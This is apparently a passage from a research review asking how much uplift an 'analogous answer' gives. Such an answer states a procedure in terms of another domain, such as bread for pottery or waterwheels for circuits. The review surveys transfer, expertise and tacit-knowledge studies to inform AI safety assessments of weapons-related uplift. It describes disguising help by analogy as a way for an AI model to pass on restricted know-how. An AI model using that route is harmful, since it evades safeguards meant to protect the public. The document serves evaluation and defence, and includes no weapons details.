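An analogy can carry over the structure of a procedure, meaning the order of the steps and the purpose of each. It does not supply the particulars of the target domain, such as exact quantities, materials and tolerances (how far a quantity can be off before the result fails). For example, a beginner who wants to fire a clay pot but has only a baker's instructions for a loaf of bread might learn the order of the steps, but not which clay to use or how hot to fire it.

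| Baker's instruction | What carries over to the pot | What goes wrong if copied |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the shaped dough for an hour | Wait between shaping and heating | Dough is rising, but clay is drying, which can take days |
| Put it in a hot oven | Heat makes the change permanent | A kiln should start cool and warm slowly, or steam can burst the pot |
| Bake at 230°C for 40 minutes | Keep it hot for long enough | Pottery typically needs around 1,000°C or more, and a firing takes many hours |
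| Let it cool before slicing | Let it cool before handling | A pot that cools too fast can crack, so the kiln stays shut |

A beginner who copies the baker's numbers ends up with a dry pot that softens again in water. No single conversion factor would correct the numbers, because the temperature has to be about four times higher, while the waiting time has to increase from an hour to days. The instruction about the hot oven is misleading, because the beginner has to do the opposite and can't learn this from the baker's advice.

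The beginner can still use the structure to work out what to look up: how long to wait, how hot to make the kiln and how slowly to cool it. A beginner's guide to pottery or the clay's packaging will answer most of those questions. For a person with internet access, then, losing the particulars matters little when they are easy to look up and the person knows to look. It matters far more when they are hard to find, or when the analogy makes a wrong value seem so natural that nobody thinks to check it. A rough guess might also succeed if the temperature can be off by 200 degrees, but a glaze that melts properly only within a narrow range needs an accurate figure.

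The marching band experiment probably understates this loss. Its students rarely put a wrong number into the method, but every number they needed was in the problem. The beginner making a pot has no kiln temperature to substitute for the baker's 230°C, and has to find one or guess. On the other hand, the band problem required a lot of calculation, while someone following instructions for a pot may have little to work out once they have the right figures.

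### When one idea is enough

Some questions, like the doctor's problem that Gick and Holyoak used, have answers with hardly any specific details. Someone who knows that the analogy applies may find an analogous answer to such a question nearly as useful as a direct one.

The same idea can be easier to use in some settings than in others. In *The effects of retrieval versus study on analogical problem solving*, Corral, Carpenter and St. Hilaire (2023) taught students three of four problems that share the converging solution, then tested them on the fourth. They awarded a third of a point each for dividing the force, sending it along different routes and having it all arrive together. On a test a week later, 106 students averaged 0.58 on the problem about a general but only 0.28 on one about lighting a model ship in a dark aquarium. The general's problem also produced the highest scores in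 three further experiments that tested students immediately. Students weren't told to use the earlier examples, so these scores partly reflect failures to notice the analogy.

How much the disguise reduces the help a person gets therefore depends on what that person is missing, as well as on the task. A beginner who has never fired a pot needs the whole procedure and all its figures. A potter whose pots keep bursting may need only the idea that steam is bursting them, because the potter already knows how to dry the clay for longer and warm the kiln more slowly. A remark about cutting slits in a pie crust to let steam escape could supply that idea.

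## Comparisons of novices and experts

People who know the target domain, such as a potter who hears the remark about the pie crust, can use more of an analogous answer than beginners can, but they also need less help. Whether uplift rises or falls with expertise depends on which effect is larger.

### Sorting physics problems

Experts often see a structure that novices miss in the same text. In the best-known demonstration, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 mechanics problems on cards into groups by how they would solve them. They did this without pencil or paper.

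The PhD students made 8.4 piles on average and the undergraduates 8.6, and both groups sorted the problems much the same way the second time. But the two groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disc. Six of the eight PhD students paired two problems that look quite different but can both be solved with conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they were working out the physics and not just going by the objects.

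Chi and colleagues then put together 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, so that two problems about springs might need different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them mostly by object, and also made a pile called "Conservation of Energy" from two problems that mention energy but depend mainly on conservation of momentum. A physics professor, who had already spent time thinking about how to solve the problems, sorted all but one by the expected law. A fourth-year physics major fell in between, naming laws but keeping separate piles for force problems with springs, pulleys and inclined planes, and often choosing the wrong law. Only one person was tested at each level, but the intermediate result matters for the question of who gains most from an analogy.

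Novices and experts differed more in what they inferred from the text than in which parts of it they noticed. When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a physics problem was, the two groups chose largely the same words, though the graduate students chose fewer. But when two physicists explained how they would approach each problem, they relied on features the text did not state, such as a "before and after situation". Two novices, both with an A in mechanics, mentioned things the text named, such as friction and gravity. They could not describe a general approach, and either made vague remarks about relating one thing to another or went straight to equations.

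Similarly, an electrician who reads the waterwheel answer to the question about lamps would see that neither loop depends on the other, while a beginner may see only two wheels, two valves and some pipe. Expertise in the source domain would not be enough to understand the answer as an electrician does, because a plumber may know nothing about batteries.

Researchers have since run sorting studies in fields as varied as clinical psychology, wine tasting and dinosaurs, according to *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012). The divide between novices and experts is less sharp than the original result suggests. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre had people judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on structure, but surface similarity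 clearly hurt their performance too. Novices relied mostly on surface features, though they could use principles. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) also describes novices' sorting as more complex than a two-way split, with advanced novices mixing surface and structure.

The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, which summarizes Menendez's 2026 research, suggests that some failures of transfer happen because teachers and learners group things differently. An expert who easily sees through a disguised answer may therefore misjudge how it looks to a novice. If only experts rate such answers in a safety assessment, they will probably overestimate how much a novice could do with them.

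### Useful and misleading examples

Sorting tasks test what people notice, but not whether they can use it. Novick tested use in 1988, and Dune Ives's 1996 master's thesis on analogical problem solving reports the main figures. Novick classed students as experts if they had scored 690 to 770 on the mathematics section of the SAT, and as novices if they had scored 500 to 650. On a test that required mathematical knowledge, 54% of the experts carried over the solution from an earlier example, compared with 29% of the stronger novices and 22% of the weaker ones.

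These rates of transfer don't measure uplift, because the high scorers would probably have solved more of the problems even without an example. Still, the differences between groups are informative. The stronger novices' rate was only 7 points higher than the weaker novices', while the experts' rate was 25 points higher than the stronger novices'. If skill with analogies generally develops this late in training, people with a little training would not do much better than complete beginners.

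Novick was also interested in misleading examples, which share objects with the new problem but need a different solution. *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* (2014) explains that novices go by surface features, so they should be more likely than experts to try a misleading example's solution. Examples that share only structure with the new problem should help experts more, and examples that share both surface features and structure should help both groups.

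The harm a bad analogy does depends largely on how long a person sticks with it. Someone who builds on the wrong method for a week may have to start again, while someone who drops it after two minutes loses little time. Experts should drop it sooner because they know what a sensible intermediate result looks like, but they can get stuck too. Bilalic and colleagues (2008) gave chess players positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, although the strongest players were the least affected.

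Experts can also lose track of detail. *Expertise as mental set* describes studies in which baseball experts were worse than novices at recognizing the exact sentences of a baseball story, and expert radiologists were worse at recognizing normal X-rays they had seen before. The experts had processed the material more abstractly, which often helps but loses details. An expert who reads an analogous answer might similarly mistake it for a procedure they already know and overlook the one step that differs.

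### Engineers designing a car-rental machine

The students in these experiments worked on short problems that somebody else had chosen. In *Spontaneous Analogising in Engineering Design*, Ball, Ormerod and Morley studied a longer and messier task. They asked eight company engineers and eight master's students to spend about an hour designing an outdoor machine that rents out cars, takes payment and hands over the keys. The engineers had 15.1 years of design experience on average, and the students, whom Ball and colleagues call novices, had 3.5. All the participants thought aloud, and nobody suggested to them that they use analogies.

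Ball and colleagues counted two kinds of analogy. In the first, the designer recognized a familiar type of problem and applied a general solution, such as a low, angled screen that both tall and short people can read. In the second, the designer borrowed from a particular case. For example, one expert imagined a small robot that would fetch car keys from pegs, like the machines that fetch suits at some dry cleaners.

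| Analogies per hour | Engineers | Master's students |
|---|---|---|
| From general knowledge of a type of problem | 53.1 | 16.5 |
| From one particular case | 11.3 | 29.4 |
| Both kinds together | 64.4 | 45.9 |

The engineers made more analogies overall, but only because they drew more on general knowledge. The students drew on particular cases more than twice as often as the engineers did. An analogous answer from an AI model is more like a particular case, because the reader has to match it piece by piece. This evidence suggests that people with a few years' training already often reason this way when they work in their own field.

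The study has clear limits. One researcher did all the coding, without knowing who was an expert, and no second person checked it. Ball and colleagues did not score the quality of the analogies, so the students may have borrowed often but badly. When designers in either group borrowed from a particular case, surface likeness usually seemed to have reminded them of it. Most of these cases were fairly close to the task, such as ticket machines, while a disguised answer could come from much further away. Ball and colleagues also cite Casakin and Goldschmidt (1999), who found that both novice and expert designers used visual analogies effectively when told to, but much less on their own.

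Goldwater and colleagues propose that expertise largely determines how often people recall examples by their underlying principle. This would help explain why scientists draw distant analogies more readily than students do in laboratory studies.

### Guidance that stops helping

Guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as learners gain skill, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In a 1998 study by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, inexperienced electrical trainees learned best from circuit diagrams with explanations written into them. After more training, they did better with the diagrams alone. The usual explanation is that skilled people still have to read the extra text and reconcile it with what they know. Experts also tend to solve problems in fewer steps, as *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* notes, so detailed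 guidance takes them through steps they no longer need.

Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) found in their meta-analysis, *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, that extra guidance helped learners with little prior knowledge by about half a standard deviation and hindered those with more by slightly less. These studies measured learning, however, which may not matter to someone who wants to finish a task.

An analogous answer probably makes this problem worse for experts. They have to translate it before they can tell whether it contains anything new, and often it won't. Their uplift could be slightly negative, because they spend time decoding advice they already knew. The exception is an expert who lacks one idea, like the potter with the bursting pots.

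Teaching people how to use analogies also seems to help novices more than experts. Ives tested 116 students, some of whom were first trained to solve problems by analogy. The training made no difference to the better problem solvers, but it had a moderate to large benefit for the weaker ones when the example was missing some information, such as its solution. *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* reports a similar result from classroom experiments and suggests that most of the experts had already picked up the method from experience. Novices' low success rate with analogies can therefore improve, and a trial that tests only first attempts could understate what they would manage later.

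People who know more about a subject do not, on average, gain more from new information about it. *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier et al., 2022) combined 8,776 results. Knowledge before a lesson correlated well with knowledge after it (0.53), so people who started ahead mostly stayed ahead. But prior knowledge had almost no correlation with how much people gained as a share of what they had left to learn (−0.06). This second correlation varied so much across studies that a new study could plausibly find a value between about −0.7 and 0.6.

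An average correlation near zero could mean that prior knowledge rarely matters, or that it helps in some lessons and hinders in others. It could also mean that people with moderate knowledge gain a lot while beginners and experts gain little, because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, found that prior knowledge predicted transfer on only some types of problem among their 178 participants, which is another reason to distrust a single average.

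### Ability and motivation

Experts differ from novices in more than what they have learned. This is clearest in Novick's study, which grouped students by their scores on a mathematics test. A student may score 750 because of good teaching, natural ability or hard work, and the comparison cannot separate these. Chi's PhD students had come through years of selection, during which people who struggled to see the structure of physics problems had probably left the field. Some of the gap between these students and the novices may have existed before either group studied mechanics.

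This matters more for disguised answers than for plain ones. *Knowledge Representations* points out that when two problems don't look alike, solvers have to rely on their ability to retrieve the earlier solution. A distant analogy removes the surface cues that less able people could otherwise use, so it may widen a gap that comes from ability rather than training.

Motivation could distort the comparison in either direction. Ball and colleagues paid every participant £15. That may mean less to a working engineer than to a student, but the engineer may take more pride in the design. Somebody who badly wants to finish a project might also put up with days of confusion that a paid volunteer would not.

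For some purposes, the cause of the difference between novices and experts does not matter. If people within each group are randomly assigned to get the analogous answer or not, the measured uplift is a fair estimate for that group, whatever else sets the group apart. An AI company that wants to know how much an answer would help engineering graduates can test engineering graduates without asking whether their degree or their ability explains the result. The cause does matter for predicting how much the answer would help a novice who took a course first. That prediction requires teaching the target domain to a random half of a group of beginners, then comparing how much the analogous answer helps each half.

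### The case for people in the middle

People with partial training in the target domain, or with training in a neighbouring one, may gain the most from an analogous answer, because they still need help and know enough to translate it. No study described here has tested this directly, and researchers still disagree about whether novices or experts gain more even from AI help that involves no analogy.

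The reasoning is easier to check with numbers. The uplift from an analogous answer equals the uplift from the plain answer multiplied by the retained share. Suppose that three groups attempt the same repair, with these invented success rates:

| Group | Internet alone | With plain answer | Uplift from plain answer | Retained share | Uplift from analogous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 60% | 50 points | 20% | 10 points |
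| Partly trained | 35% | 80% | 45 points | 60% | 27 points |
| Experts | 85% | 95% | 10 points | 90% | 9 points |

The uplift from the plain answer falls only from 50 points for novices to 45 for the partly trained group. The uplift from the analogous answer therefore rises between these groups if the share of the plain answer's uplift that it retains grows by more than a ninth. Here that share triples, to 60%. Between the partly trained group and the experts, the uplift from the plain answer falls from 45 points to 10. The retained share would have to grow 4.5 times, to 270%, to keep the uplift from the analogous answer from falling too. The analogous answer would then have to give experts 2.7 times as much uplift as the plain one.

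With other numbers, a different group gains the most. If the answer is a single idea, like the converging rays, novices might retain 70% of its value and gain 35 points, while a partly trained group that retained 75% would gain about 34. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for tasks with many steps, where the reader has to adapt each step and look up the missing details.

The existing evidence is mixed. The physics major who sorted by both law and object had some of the knowledge that translation requires, and the master's students in the design study were already borrowing from particular cases. But Novick's stronger novices did only slightly better than the weaker ones. Training in a neighbouring field could also backfire by supplying habits that feel right but are wrong in the new field. For example, a professional baker who takes up pottery may be more confident than a complete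 beginner that the kiln should be preheated, although pots usually go into a cold kiln.

A trial could refute the hypothesis by setting people at each level of training a task with many steps and giving them the internet alone, the plain answer or the analogous answer. If novices or experts gained at least as many points from the analogous answer as the partly trained group did, and the groups were large enough to rule out chance, the hypothesis would be wrong for that kind of task. A higher success rate among experts would not refute it, because many of them would have succeeded with the internet alone.

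The hypothesis could also appear to hold just because the task is easy for experts. If 85% of them succeed with the internet alone, no help can raise their success rate by more than 15 points. A fair test needs a task that experts often fail. The researchers would also have to compare how much of the plain answer's benefit each group retains when the answer comes through the analogy. If the partly trained group also gained the most from the plain answer, and retained no larger a share of that gain than novices did, its advantage would have nothing to do with translating the analogy and might just reflect better manual skills.

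The answer would affect whom researchers should recruit. Many of the people covered by Anthropic's threshold for known weapons would have training in a field closely related to the target domain. If these people gain the most from analogous answers, a trial that recruited only people without scientific training would underestimate the help the threshold concerns.

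## Reviews of far transfer and what they cover

Many psychologists believe that people rarely use what they learned in one subject when they work in another. If that held for every kind of learning, an analogous answer would give almost no uplift to any recipient. More than a century of research supports the belief, but much of that research did not test whether people can apply a given solution to a known problem.

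### From Thorndike to Detterman

Around 1900, many schools taught Latin and mathematics in the belief that hard subjects strengthen the mind in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether training one skill improves others. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they were much faster. They did other marking tasks before and after the training to show whether the improvement had spread. In the first of three papers, which describes tests on six people, Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improvement spread only where two tasks had identical elements, and that improving one skill could harm a similar one.

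Thorndike later gave everyday examples. Addition helps with multiplication because multiplication is largely addition, and Latin helps with French because the learner needs many of the same facts. On this view, far transfer should be rare because distant subjects have little in common. But this conclusion went well beyond the evidence. Thorndike and Woodworth used "function" loosely, for anything from spelling to chess and reasoning, while their experiments trained much simpler skills.

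The theory makes no clear prediction about analogous answers, because the prediction depends on what counts as an element. Water pipes and electric wires share no parts or tools, but they share the principle that each waterwheel or lamp needs its own complete loop. An experiment by Charles Judd (1908) suggests that a shared principle should count. Boys threw darts at a target under water, and when Judd changed the depth, those who had learned how water bends light adjusted better than those who had only practised.

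In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman wrote that reviewers were "in almost total agreement that little transfer occurs". Econlib's *The Return of the Voice of Cold, Hard Truth* quotes his advice for teaching people something: "Don't teach them something else and expect them to figure out" what you meant. An analogous answer does teach something else, and leaves the reader to work out the harmful application. But Detterman was concerned with schools, where a method that works for one student in five is a failure, while the same success rate among readers would be a serious finding in a safety assessment.

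Unlike Detterman, Halpern (1998) wrote that numerous studies had shown that critical thinking could transfer to new settings. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a literature in which some researchers find hardly any transfer, some find it everywhere, and some think the concept is unworkable.

### Nine ways for a setting to differ

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long disagreement over far transfer on comparisons of "apples and oranges". Two researchers could both report on far transfer when one had tested people in a different subject and the other had tested them a year after training. Barnett and Ceci therefore classify studies on nine dimensions.

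Three of these describe what people transfer. The skill can be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The improvement can be in speed, in accuracy or in the choice of approach. The demands on memory can range from only carrying out a method to first having to recall it and recognize that it fits.

The other six dimensions describe how far the new setting is from the old one. The table applies them to a beginner who asks how to wire two lamps and gets the answer about waterwheels.

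| Dimension | A near and a far case | The beginner with the waterwheel answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | two branches of biology; science and art | Far: plumbing to electricity |
| Place | the same room; school and the beach | Near: the text can lie on the workbench |
| Time | the same session; years later | Near at first, further as a project goes on |
| Function | two academic tasks; schoolwork and play | Near: the beginner asked in order to do this job |
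| Social setting | alone both times; alone and in a group | Near for someone who works alone |
| Form | two written tests; a lecture and wood carving | Far: reading about pipes, then handling wires |

A beginner given the plain answer would face the same distances as one given the analogous answer in every row except the first. Both have to go from reading text to using wire strippers, so the distance in form lowers success with either answer. Only the analogous answer adds a distance in subject, and the retained share measures the effect of that distance. The dimensions may interact, though. Two weeks later, both readers have to remember what the switch does, but the reader of the analogous answer also has to remember that the valve stood for the switch.

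The beginner needs something closer to a principle than to a procedure from the waterwheel answer, namely that each lamp needs its own complete path. The text lists steps, but nobody can carry them out on a battery. Using the answer relies heavily on memory for someone who read a similar passage years ago, but only lightly for a person who asked the question and kept the reply.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that any single effect size for far transfer is "misguided". They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but note that nobody had tested the critical conditions for many important questions. About three quarters of the students who had just read about the general and got a hint succeeded. On Barnett and Ceci's scheme, the problem those students solved was far from the story in subject but near it in almost everything else.

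### Training the mind with chess and memory games

The best-known recent evidence against far transfer comes from cognitive training, in which people do demanding exercises for weeks or months, hoping to become sharper in general. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined existing meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The data cover 1,555 effects from 332 samples, with 21,968 participants. The training programmes were working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess lessons, and games that combine mental and physical exercise.

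Studies in this field report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. With an effect of 0.5, the average trained person does better than about 69% of the control group, compared with 50% if the training has no effect. Sala and colleagues counted improvement on other memory tasks after working-memory training as near transfer. They counted improvement in areas such as reasoning, language or processing speed as far transfer, whichever programme people had trained on.

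| What the analysis controlled for | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Placebo effects | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.00 |

To control for placebo effects, Sala and colleagues used only studies whose control groups also did something engaging and mentally demanding. People who know they are in the trained group may try harder on the final test, and comparing them with a control group that did nothing would not correct for this.

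Publication bias arises because journals prefer positive results. Small studies produce noisy results, so if journals publish only those that happen to find large effects, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Sala and colleagues mostly corrected for this by fitting a line through the results and estimating the effect that a perfectly precise study would have found. The bias is likely to be severe here, since the typical group had about 20 people, and detecting an effect of 0.30 reliably takes groups of around 175.

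When the first test for bias left no clear evidence of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero. This rule pulls the final figure towards zero, but it can't explain much of the result, because far transfer was already down to 0.04 with demanding control activities and no correction for bias. Differences between the programmes were also no larger than chance would produce. Sala and colleagues call the lack of generalization an "invariant of human cognition", although they acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the findings apply only to the programmes and populations they examined. Gobet and Sala's later review, *Cognitive Training*, again puts the overall effect of far transfer at zero.

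This is strong evidence about mental exercise, but it doesn't show that analogous answers are useless. Chess lessons don't give a child the answers to a mathematics test, in chess terms or any other. They could help only by improving some general ability that mathematics also needs, such as memory or concentration. The waterwheel passage contains the solution to the beginner's own problem, so the difficulty is in translating it, not in a lack of memory or concentration. Even if chess lessons had no effect on mathematics, every reader of the waterwheel passage could still wire the lamps correctly.

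The training results do bear on whether working through many analogous answers would make a person generally capable in the target domain. Someone who decodes a dozen passages about water might learn a dozen things about circuits, but nothing in these data suggests that this would help them judge a fault that none of the passages covered.

### Comparing examples

Two other meta-analyses concern people who learn particular material and then use it, which is closer to what a reader of an analogous answer does. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 tests from 57 experiments in which some learners compared two or more examples. The others studied examples one at a time, studied a single example or an unrelated one, had ordinary lessons, or had no study phase. Learners who compared examples did better by 0.50 standard deviations on average (95%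 confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). Effects in individual experiments ranged from −0.21 to 1.94.

Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 features that might explain this variation, and four made a reliable difference. Effects were larger when learners looked for similarities between the examples, when they got the general principle after the comparison, when the material was perceptual, and when the test came immediately.

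The distance of transfer was not one of the four, but Alfieri and colleagues define "near" and "far" in their own way. For procedures, they call transfer near if learners can apply the solution unchanged to a problem that looks different, and far if learners have to modify it. Going from the general's army to the doctor's rays is therefore near transfer in their data, although Barnett and Ceci would call it distant in subject. The same experiment could easily count as evidence that "near transfer is common" in one review and that "far transfer is rare" in another.

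Their far category corresponds to cases where an analogous answer needs adaptation. The lack of a reliable difference means that comparing examples may help about as much when the solution needs changing as when it doesn't. People may still not succeed equally often in the two cases. In the marching band experiments, most mistakes occurred during adaptation.

### Practising from memory

People who try to recall material usually remember it better than people who reread it. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, reviewed studies of practice tests to see whether this advantage extends to new questions. They found that it did, by 0.40 standard deviations across 192 effects from 122 experiments with 10,396 people.

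The advantage varied widely around this average. It was 0.58 when only the format of the test changed, for instance from multiple choice to written answers, and 0.32 when people had to apply the material or draw inferences from it. Among problem-solving tasks, it was 0.59 for medical diagnosis and treatment, though the later cases were often nearly the same as the practice cases. It was only 0.045 for worked examples, where students study a solved problem and then solve others.

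The advantage depended most on whether the new question had the same answer as the old one. It was 0.58 when the answers matched and 0.28 when they did not. In one experiment, practising recalling who sold Louisiana to Thomas Jefferson did not help people recall what he had bought. Richer practice, such as practice followed by an explanation of the answer, also helped, but simply being told the right answer did not. Without either richer practice or a matching answer, the advantage was 0.21, and it fell to about zero when Pan and Rickard corrected for publication bias.

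An analogous answer never matches in this literal sense, because the reader learns "open the valve" and has to produce "close the switch". But much of the benefit of practice tests comes from better memory, which matters little to someone with the text in front of them. The result is more relevant to someone who read the answer some time ago and no longer has it.

### From standard deviations to success rates

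The two averages, 0.40 and 0.50, measure how much one way of studying beats another, so neither is an estimate of uplift from an analogy. Pan and Rickard's control groups reread the same material, and many of Alfieri and colleagues' control groups saw the same examples one after another. Uplift from an answer depends on the difference between having the answer and not having it, which could be much larger.

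If a review gives only an average effect in standard deviations, readers also can't tell how many more people would finish a difficult task, because that depends on the baseline success rate. Suppose that skill at a task follows a bell curve and that everyone above some level succeeds. If 50% of the control group succeeds, help worth 0.5 standard deviations raises the success rate to 69%, an uplift of 19 points. If only 10% succeeds, the same help raises the rate to about 22%, an uplift of 12 points.

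By the same arithmetic, the cognitive-training figure would be a poor forecast. Without a story, about 10% of people solve the doctor's problem. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations, Sala and colleagues' average for far transfer before any correction, would raise that to about 12%. In the experiments, the general's story with a hint raised it to about 75%, an effect of nearly two standard deviations. An assessor who cited the rarity of far transfer to dismiss a disguised answer would have been wrong by more than 60 percentage points on this problem, the most studied analogy in the field, though a task with many steps would probably show a much smaller effect.

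## Observations of scientists at work and of past weapons programmes

Scientists spend months on their problems and have to find their own analogies, whereas the doctor's problem takes a few minutes and the experimenter supplies the analogy. Historians have credited some scientists with using very distant analogies. Ernest Rutherford, for example, supposedly worked out the structure of the atom by comparing it with the solar system. If distant analogies often solve real problems, experiments with puzzles may underestimate how much a disguised answer would help.

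### A year of laboratory meetings

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university. In *How scientists think* (1997), he explains that he recorded the scientists' weekly meetings because they often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed. Two coders went through 16 of these meetings and found 99 analogies, about six per meeting. They counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change an idea.

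Forty of the analogies stayed within one organism, 57 drew on a different organism, and only two came from outside biology. The scientists used those two to explain a point to colleagues, not to form a hypothesis or to design or fix an experiment.

The scientists relied on close analogies for practical work. When an experiment failed, they often thought of a similar one and proposed replacing the faulty step with the matching step from it. A step borrowed from such a similar experiment probably needs little change to its quantities and materials.

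The scientists also had help noticing analogies. For 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms, they had searched a computer database for genes whose sequence resembled that of the gene they were studying. If biologists already knew what the matching gene did, the scientists inferred that theirs might do the same. The search gave them a particular case to look at, as a hint does for a student.

Saner and Schunn (1999), in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, found a similar pattern among psychologists. About 80% of the 67 analogies they recorded stayed within psychology, both in laboratory meetings and in colloquia, where researchers present largely finished work. Colloquium speakers and their audiences used 71% of their analogies from other fields to support a point, whereas laboratory groups mentioned such analogies but never reasoned from them. The percentages imply only about seven analogies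 from other fields in each setting, so this is a difference between five in colloquia and none in laboratory meetings.

Saner and Schunn suggest that the historical record is misleading because scientists add distant analogies later, to explain a discovery to other people, while the close analogies that helped them make it tend to disappear from the record. When Dunbar interviewed the scientists he studied after a meeting, they rarely remembered the analogies they had made in it. Researchers who only interview participants after a trial could therefore miss much of how those participants used an analogy.

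### Why people use structure outside the laboratory

According to Dunbar and Blanchette's *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, Dunbar's scientists also frequently drew analogies from structural similarities, while students in many experiments mostly recall examples that look similar.

The task may explain the difference. Blanchette and Dunbar (1998), in *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, asked people to imagine they were consultants to a campaign for or against eliminating a budget deficit, and gave them 20 minutes to think of analogies. Of the 262 they produced, 73% shared the structure of the deficit problem but had nothing to do with money, politics or economics. In a fuller set of experiments published in 2000, people who made up their own analogies again mostly chose sources that looked unlike the target. But when they had to recall sources the experimenters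 had chosen, surface likeness largely determined which ones they recalled.

Critics reply that people who make up an analogy may not be recalling anything. Trench (2014), in *Explaining the abundance of distant analogies in naturalistic observations of experts*, points out that they can invent a case to fit, build on a familiar metaphor, or discard the close analogies they think of first. When experimenters controlled for this by having participants argue from their own experiences, participants again tended to recall episodes that resembled the target on the surface. Defenders of the real-world studies have objected that laboratory participants read trivial stories without much thought. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, address that objection and still conclude that people retrieve surface matches more readily than distant analogies.

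The apparent conflict also shrinks once distance is separated from surface likeness, because a source can look quite different from the target and still come from a neighbouring subject. Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, recorded seven hours of discussion in an economics reading group. In 78% of the analogies, the two things compared shared no obvious surface features, yet half of those analogies stayed within economics.

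How often people go outside their field varies widely. The table combines the results above with figures that Kretz and Krawczyk cite for engineers and political articles.

| Who | What they were doing | Analogies from outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologists | planning, fixing and explaining experiments | 2% |
| Psychologists | discussing and presenting research | about 20% |
| Engineers | designing products | 45% |
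| Economists | discussing published papers | 47% |
| Writers of political articles | addressing a general audience | 77% |

Part of this variation comes from the coding, since Kretz and Krawczyk counted finance, statistics and game theory as economics. Trench's explanation is that people easily produce distant analogies when they understand the target better than their audience does, as teachers and politicians usually do. People who are still trying to understand a problem, whether biologists or students, seldom produce them. If Trench is right, a beginner would struggle to construct a good analogy for an unfamiliar subject, or to judge one that an AI model proposed.

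A distant analogy may still be useful to someone who receives one. Dunbar's scientists knew plenty of closer cases and had little reason to look for distant ones, but the reader of a disguised answer may have nothing better than the analogy it provides.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

Even a reader who translates an analogous answer perfectly gets only the knowledge that someone put into words. Tacit knowledge consists of the skills and insights that people have but find difficult to document or teach. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on earlier research to distinguish three kinds of it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organization SecureBio in October 2026.

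Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but often hasn't, such as many potters' knowledge that clay is still damp if it feels cold against the cheek. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how hard to press on clay as it turns on the wheel. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group. In a workshop where one potter mixes the glazes and another loads the kiln, each may know things that the other relies on.

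A plain answer from an AI model can include the tip about cold clay, because some potters have written it down. An analogous answer might instead give the baker's version, that dough is ready when a dent springs back slowly, which doesn't help with clay. An analogous answer can therefore lose weak tacit knowledge that a plain answer can include. Neither can teach somatic knowledge, such as the right pressure on the wheel.

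### Five weapons programmes

The best-known evidence that documents are not enough to build a weapon comes from the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In her 2012 article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argued that gathering the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee a working weapon. In her 2015 book of the same name, which covers the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, she concludes that weapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much their sponsors invest.

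Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and she replies. By their account, the American programme could research, produce and test weapons, but in almost three decades it never made one that suited the military. The Soviet programme started 20 years earlier, yet by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much as the American one.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes many of these difficulties to failures to transfer knowledge. Laboratories adapt written procedures to their own conditions and rarely record the changes. The American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, even within the same programme. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. The book also describes how the US government, after experienced staff retired,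 had trouble remaking a foam for nuclear missile warheads that its own suppliers had once produced.

She also found that scientists trained in one branch of biology could not easily work in another. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarizes, she argues that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not readily become weapons expertise. This weakens the case that people from neighbouring fields gain the most from analogous answers, since their training may carry over less well than it seems. She also argues that AI does not remove the barrier, because using new tools requires new expertise. But she was speaking in January 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

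These programmes had their information in plain terms and still struggled, which is a reason to expect less uplift from plain answers. We cannot use their history to estimate how much more uplift is lost when the answer is about an analogous subject.

### What a handful of cases can show

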